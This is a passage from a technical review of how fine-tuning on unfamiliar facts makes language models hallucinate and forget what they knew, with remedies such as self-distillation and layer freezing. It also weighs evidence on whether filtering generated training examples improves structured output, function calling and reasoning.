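The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the training examples were known and half unknown, its accuracy on test questions peaked after it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, usually within 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes it had learned every example, and its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

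A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. In the half-and-half set, learning all the unknown examples raises U from 0 to 0.5 and should cost about 4.2 points, which matches the observed fall. The formula alone doesn't prove that the unknown facts caused the errors, because the model had also trained for longer. But when Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples, long training did little harm.

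A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point in training, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the loss. But a model trained only on the highly known facts scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for one trained on the "maybe known" facts, which seem to give more practice in recalling things the model knows less firmly.

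The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%.

### Forgetting known facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tracked this forgetting in open models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it couldn't recall, then tested it on other reliably recalled facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only facts the model could already recall, accuracy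 stayed stable and ended at 95.8%.

The errors therefore came from learning the new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on "maybe known" questions. These errors differ from those in Kalai and colleagues' theory, which concern facts that a model never learned reliably.

One remedy is to freeze part of the network during fine-tuning. A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts. Kaplan and colleagues updated one kind of layer and froze the other.

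| What they trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the question format, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. This could suit a company teaching a model a JSON format, but not one that wants it to memorise table names. The method was less dependable on two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where training all the attention weights still caused forgetting. The researchers had to restrict training to one weight matrix in each attention layer.

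### Learning new facts with self-distillation

The second remedy, *self-distillation*, lets the model learn new facts while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format. They saved a frozen copy, the teacher, and continued training the model, now the student, on both known and new facts. The loss was

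L = L_task + λ L_distill.

L_task is the ordinary training loss. For each token position, the second term compares the two models' probabilities:

L_distill = τ² × average of KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Both distributions are computed from logits divided by τ, and the researchers set τ to 0.5 and λ to 1. If training on a new fact about one city would also change the answers about many other cities, the second term discourages that change.

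The teacher lacks the new facts, so this term also works against learning them. Even so, the share of new facts the student learned was less than 1.5 percentage points below that with standard fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, to 91%. On the two larger models, held-out accuracy was about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% with standard fine-tuning.

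Methods that limit changes to the weights worked much less well. LoRA, weight decay and penalties for moving away from the earlier weights all left held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. So developers can't assume that a small LoRA adapter will preserve a model's existing knowledge.

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, to see whether the remedies also work on ordinary data.

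| Version | Held-out known facts | Responses preferred by a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The model scored only about 2.5 points lower after standard fine-tuning, a much smaller drop than in the main experiment. This is probably because Alpaca is mostly about following instructions and contains relatively few unfamiliar facts.

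### Why similar names interfere

Learning new facts might cause a model to forget old ones for several reasons. Training on questions the model can't answer might teach it a general habit of guessing. The network might run out of capacity. Or new facts might interfere with old ones with similar internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had name-like labels built from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`.

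The model learned every new fact in both conditions. With a million facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand to a million. A general habit of guessing or a lack of capacity should have caused similar forgetting in both conditions.

The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of label by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like label with random ones. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

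| Label | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal vectors. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector k that the network uses to look up an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by approximately

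step size × answer term × (k_new · k_old).

The answer term sets the size and direction of the change, and the last factor determines how much of it carries over to each old fact. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. The vector for `Loc_fcfb46ee` is much less similar to Milan's, so learning the location of `Loc_fcfb46ee` barely changes the model's prediction for Milan.

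Despite this result, teaching a model Wikidata's arbitrary identifiers may not be safe. The experiment put the random identifier in the question, but to write a Wikidata query, the model has to produce the identifier from an ordinary name like Sergei Eisenstein, so the simplified model predicts interference with facts about similar people.

### Disagreement about the mechanism

Two other studies also found that learning new facts damages old ones, but they place the damage in different parts of the network. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models forgot much of what they had learned about the original people, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. Attention patterns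 stayed stable, and a simple network with no attention layers behaved much the same way, so the researchers attribute the forgetting to the feed-forward layers.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that attention did change, with models paying less attention to the name of the person in the question after learning new facts. Penalising changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the errors in most of their tests. The two studies used models of very different sizes and measured attention differently, so both mechanisms may play a part.

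Dang and colleagues used four types of fact, such as a person's university or birth year. They also found that forgetting was much worse when every training example of one type was new, even if there were few such examples, than when the type also included known facts. Saving some known facts for the end of training worked better than mixing the same facts in at random. When the saved facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

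The damage was also greater on tasks with similar wording. Learning new facts in one reasoning task lowered performance by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. This could be a problem for structured output, where every example follows the same template, although Dang and colleagues did not test JSON or code.

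### What a model guesses when it doesn't know

New facts in the training set also affect how a model responds to questions it could not already answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model learns a "blind guess" from unfamiliar training examples. This guess matches how often each answer occurs in those examples, and the model uses it when it later receives an unfamiliar request.

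Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. In one set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half of those answers were B and half were C. Both resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

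This may help explain why ServiceNow's model fell back on common steps when it had no list, and why Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model was more likely to choose names that had been outputs in training. Suppose a help-desk training set contains many requests whose table the model couldn't have predicted, and the answer is usually `task`. On Kang and colleagues' account, the model will tend to write `task` for other requests whose table it can't predict, which would be a meaning error.

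The same mechanism can teach a model to decline. When the unfamiliar questions in a trivia training set were labeled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers spread the same number of "I don't know" labels randomly over the whole training set, the model's refusals no longer depended on whether it knew the answer. Refusals in a training set therefore need to be paired with requests that the model being trained can't answer.

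Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. When a correct answer scored 2 points, a wrong one −3 and declining 0, the model learned to decline unfamiliar questions. When declining also scored −3, it guessed.

### Applying this to structured output

Most of this evidence comes from closed-book questions with short factual answers. None of these studies measured forgetting in a model fine-tuned to write database queries or workflows, so any advice for structured output is an inference.

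The risk should be lowest when the prompt lists the valid names, because the model can copy them rather than memorise them. If the list is missing or incomplete, any training pair that uses a name new to the model contains an unknown fact. A company whose table names are all new to the model would be close to Dang and colleagues' worst case. Checking the output can't reveal this problem, because the output is correct whether or not the prompt includes the list.

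Developers can look for such pairs by adapting Gekhman and colleagues' test. They would run the untuned model several times on each training request, using the training prompt plus a few worked examples to show the format. A program could then check whether the correct name ever appears in the right slot. If it never does, adding the name to the prompt is usually better than deleting the pair, since users may still need that table. But if the deployed system won't have the name either, a refusal is the better training output.

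How much forgetting matters depends on what else the model has to do. A model that only answers questions about one cricket database can forget where Milan is without harm, but it still has to handle SQL and the wording of users' questions. Developers should therefore also test a fine-tuned model on tasks it could do before fine-tuning that are not in the training set.

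## How much the checking of examples contributes

Most comparisons so far set a model fine-tuned on checked examples against an untuned or prompted one. They show that fine-tuning on task examples helps, but not whether checking the examples does, because the same examples might have worked about as well unchecked. Few experiments isolate the effect of checking, and their results are mixed. On function calls, checking adds a little to a much larger gain from fine-tuning itself. On competition programming and maths, where the training outputs contain long reasoning, discarding answers judged wrong has brought no clear gain and sometimes a loss.

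### An experiment that isolates the check

The cleanest test of what checking contributes is to fine-tune two copies of a model on equal numbers of examples from the same generated pool, then compare them on the same independent test set. Researchers train one copy on examples that passed the filter and the other on examples drawn at random from the whole pool. Ideally, the two training sets contain the same requests and differ only in the answers, because filtering changes the mix of requests as well as the share of correct answers. Testing the untuned model too shows how much of the total gain comes from fine-tuning on unfiltered examples.

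Many studies instead compare training on the whole pool with training on only the examples that passed. This shows whether a developer should discard the rejected examples, but it mixes the effect of quality with the effect of quantity. Because the filtered set is smaller, a better result from it is convincing, but a worse result may be due to its size.

### Function calls and terminal tasks

*GenesisFunc* includes all three versions of the model. These are its scores on the Berkeley function-calling tests:

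| Version of Qwen3-8B | Non-live questions | Live questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 88.6% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuned, without the final checks | 92.7% | 83.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with the final checks | 93.3% | 83.8% |

Almost nine tenths of the gain came from fine-tuning without the final checks. The checks added 0.6 to 0.7 points, not much more than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points). The effect is probably real, since the checked version scored higher in all eight subcategories. But this experiment understates what checking can do. The generator had already picked the best of four candidate dialogues for each example, and the final checks flagged only about 5% of the examples for human review, too few to change the trained model much.

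In the 2024 APIGen study, Liu and colleagues trained models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters on verified function calls, then added calls that had failed the meaning check or had failed to run. Both models' Berkeley scores fell despite the larger training sets, so the rejected calls must have done some harm. The smaller model's score fell more.

Liu and colleagues released a dataset of verified examples from the two strongest of their four generators. Three people inspected 600 of these examples and still found minor faults in 28 (4.7%).

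*Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. On an easier set of tasks, filtering cut the training set from 35,100 to 25,400 examples and barely changed the score, which was 56.4 with filtering and 56.0 without. On a harder set, it cut the examples from 7,100 to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. Each score has an uncertainty of 2 to 3 points, so either difference could be due to chance, but using half the data with no loss in score still reduces the training needed. The harder set also had a larger share of failed examples, about half compared with 28% of the easier set.

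*ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, also supports using a smaller, cleaner set. In one comparison, about 35% of the raw examples exceeded the token limit, and training only on complete examples worked better than including the long ones in truncated form. In structured output, truncated examples would teach a model to stop before the last brace, and a parser can find them with very little compute.

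### Verified datasets with no unverified comparison

Two newer datasets have strong checks and good results, but neither study measures the effect of the checks.

Most pipelines start with a request and then use a model to generate the right tool calls. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the order. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 call real tools, record the outputs and then write a request that those outputs answer. After looking up the registration records for amazon.com and netflix.com, for example, it wrote a request asking which was registered first and by how many years. The reference answer is therefore based on real tool output.

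The team had Claude attempt each training task four times and kept the attempts that reached the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on 200 held-out tasks from 28.1% to 38.5%, while reinforcement learning on the same training tasks raised it to 41.5%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on such tasks helps, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the team didn't also train a model on all of Claude's attempts, including the wrong ones.

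NVIDIA's *Structured Outputs for Nemotron* describes a set of 9,949 examples of structured output. For each example, a large model wrote a new schema, a document containing the relevant facts, and three candidate outputs. A program then parsed the candidates, checked them against the schema, and picked a valid one. The pipeline can produce JSON, YAML, and XML, although the published set is listed as JSON.

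Training on this data raised the company's Nemotron Nano v3 from 80.2% to 86.9% on JSONSchemaBench, which tests whether JSON follows a given schema, and from 64.5% to 72.1% on StructEval-Text, which covers five formats. The score for TOML, a format the pipeline doesn't produce, rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, so the model learned something more general than JSON syntax.

Again, there is no version trained on unvalidated output for comparison. Generating three candidates raised the share of examples with a valid output from about 80% to more than 95%, so without this step about a fifth of the training outputs would have been invalid. That would probably have hurt the model, but NVIDIA says the design choice that mattered most was giving every example a unique schema. The validator also checks only the form of an output, not whether its content is correct.

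### Coding and maths datasets where filtering did not help

In *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues collected solutions to competition programming problems from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For part of the collection they had unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its output with the expected output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three versions of the part with tests.

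| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Solutions that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Solutions that failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The first two sets differ in size by a factor of three, so part of that gap may come from having fewer examples. The last two are the same size, and the model trained on failed solutions still scored higher on LiveCodeBench. Looking for the reason, Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions belonged to harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 solves most easy problems and fails many of the hard ones, so filtering for correct code also favors easy problems.

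The experiment shows that losing hard problems can hurt more than removing wrong answers helps. The researchers did not compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so the experiment doesn't show that correctness is worthless. On CodeContests, the difference between the last two sets almost disappears.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, controlled the number of examples. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and drew 31,600 examples from what was left, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are some of the results for maths answers:

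| Filter | Examples | Average of eight benchmarks | Maths benchmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Answers that a GPT model verified | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |

The standard errors are about 0.5 for the overall average and 1 for maths. The verified answers did worse than a random selection, and chance would not easily explain the difference. But the verifier here was a language model, which may reject correct answers to difficult problems, so the result is weaker evidence about exact checks such as unit tests. For code and science answers, other filters did best, but none was clearly better than keeping everything.

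Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes the same project's earlier set of 114,000 examples, which the developers filtered from 173,000 by checking the answers. After the new experiments, Guha and colleagues did not use answer filtering for their final set of 1.2 million.

### Why a wrong answer can still be useful

The hard-problem explanation is also supported by experiments on choosing questions, which Guha and colleagues ran before they tested answer filters. Keeping the programming questions that a model rated hardest, or the maths questions that drew the longest responses, improved average scores by 4% to 6% over random selection. A filter that removes hard questions works against that gain.

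The evidence on variety is less consistent. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a study of reasoning about images and text, found that filtering examples by difficulty or length made results worse, and attributed this to less varied answers. But Guha and colleagues got better results from one or two good sources of questions than from a mixture of 16.

Another reason is that the outputs are long. A reasoning model's solution can run to thousands of tokens, and most of its steps may be sound even if the final program fails one test. Hou and colleagues suggested the same explanation for why wrong maths answers improved transfer in their study.

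This reason mostly doesn't apply to short structured outputs. A help-desk query with the wrong table is only a few dozen tokens of JSON with no useful reasoning, and one of its most important tokens is wrong.

The damage from wrong training examples depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose 80% of the training outputs for one kind of request name the table `incident` and the other 20% name various wrong tables. The training loss is lowest when the model gives `incident` a probability of 80%. Sampling from those probabilities would then produce a wrong table about 20% of the time, but always taking the most probable token would produce `incident` every time, so scattered errors may do little harm. But if the generator misreads one kind of request nearly every time, most of the training outputs for that request are wrong and the model learns the misreading. A model judge may share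 the misreading and approve the wrong outputs, which is a reason to check meaning by running the output or asking a person.

### What a filter keeps and what it removes

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 examples, of which 20% are wrong, and a filter passes 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It keeps 7,600 correct and 200 wrong examples, so 2.6% of the 7,800 that remain are wrong. With the symbols used earlier for judges of Lean translations (e for the share that is wrong, m for the share of wrong ones accepted, f for the share of correct ones rejected), the remaining share of errors is

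em / [em + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The totals in this example don't show what happens to hard requests. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests are hard, and the generator gets 60% of the hard ones wrong and 10% of the easy ones. The overall error rate is still 20%.

| | Easy examples | Hard examples | Hard share of the set | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 20% |
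| Filter equally accurate on both | 6,920 | 880 | 11.3% | 2.6% |
| Filter passes only 60% of correct hard answers | 6,920 | 600 | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Even a filter that is equally accurate on easy and hard examples cuts the share of hard examples almost in half, because more of the hard answers are wrong. It removes mostly wrong answers, so the number of correct hard examples falls only from 800 to 760. For short outputs, this is probably a small loss. In the last row, the filter also rejects many correct hard answers, perhaps because they take too long to run or use an unusual but valid form. The number of correct hard examples then falls to 480, but the overall error rate barely changes, so a developer who looked only at that rate would not notice the loss.

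Real filters can be much less accurate than the one in this example. In *Firefly*, a language model judged 9,275 candidate tasks and kept 5,144. People then inspected 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks without knowing which were which. They judged 78% of the accepted tasks and 38% of the rejected ones sound, meaning that the task was clear, had one defensible answer and came with an answer that the tool outputs supported. If these samples are representative, the model rejected about 28% of the sound tasks and accepted about 31% of the unsound ones, reducing the unsound share from about 40% to 22%.

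### When a filter is worth its cost

Automated checks are almost always worth doing for structured output. Parsing an output, validating it against a schema and looking up the names it uses take very little compute compared with generating the example. Running the output also takes little work if a test database or simulator already exists.

Checks of meaning take more work, because they need a second model, a reference answer or a person. They are most likely to be worth the effort when the generator makes many mistakes, its mistakes follow a pattern, the model being trained is small and the outputs contain little reasoning. If the generator is strong and its few errors are scattered, the *GenesisFunc* result suggests a gain of less than a point. Even so, the checks need not take long, as *GenesisFunc*'s human review took about 15 hours in total.

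Discarding examples also wastes money. *Firefly* cost about $47,000 to generate, or about $5 per candidate task and $9 per task that the judge accepted. Losing examples matters less once a training set is large enough for its purpose. In *GenesisFunc*, going from one to five dialogues per function helped a lot, but going from five to ten helped little. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, however, programming scores were still rising at 736,000 examples.

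Developers can keep many more of the hard requests by trying each one several times, as NVIDIA did with its three candidates, instead of discarding it after one failure. If the generator gets a hard request right 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts produce at least one correct answer for 87% of the hard requests. The real figure would be lower because attempts at the same request tend to fail together, but the training set would still keep more hard requests than after one attempt. If every attempt fails, a person can write the answer.

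Before paying for a large check, a developer can estimate e, m and f separately for easy and hard requests by having people label a few hundred generated examples and comparing the labels with the filter's results. If the estimates don't make the choice clear, the developer can compare small training runs on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered examples.

The test set needs careful checking in any case. A model can learn to answer correctly despite scattered errors in its training data, but if 20% of the reference answers in a test are wrong, a model that answers every request correctly will score only about 80%.
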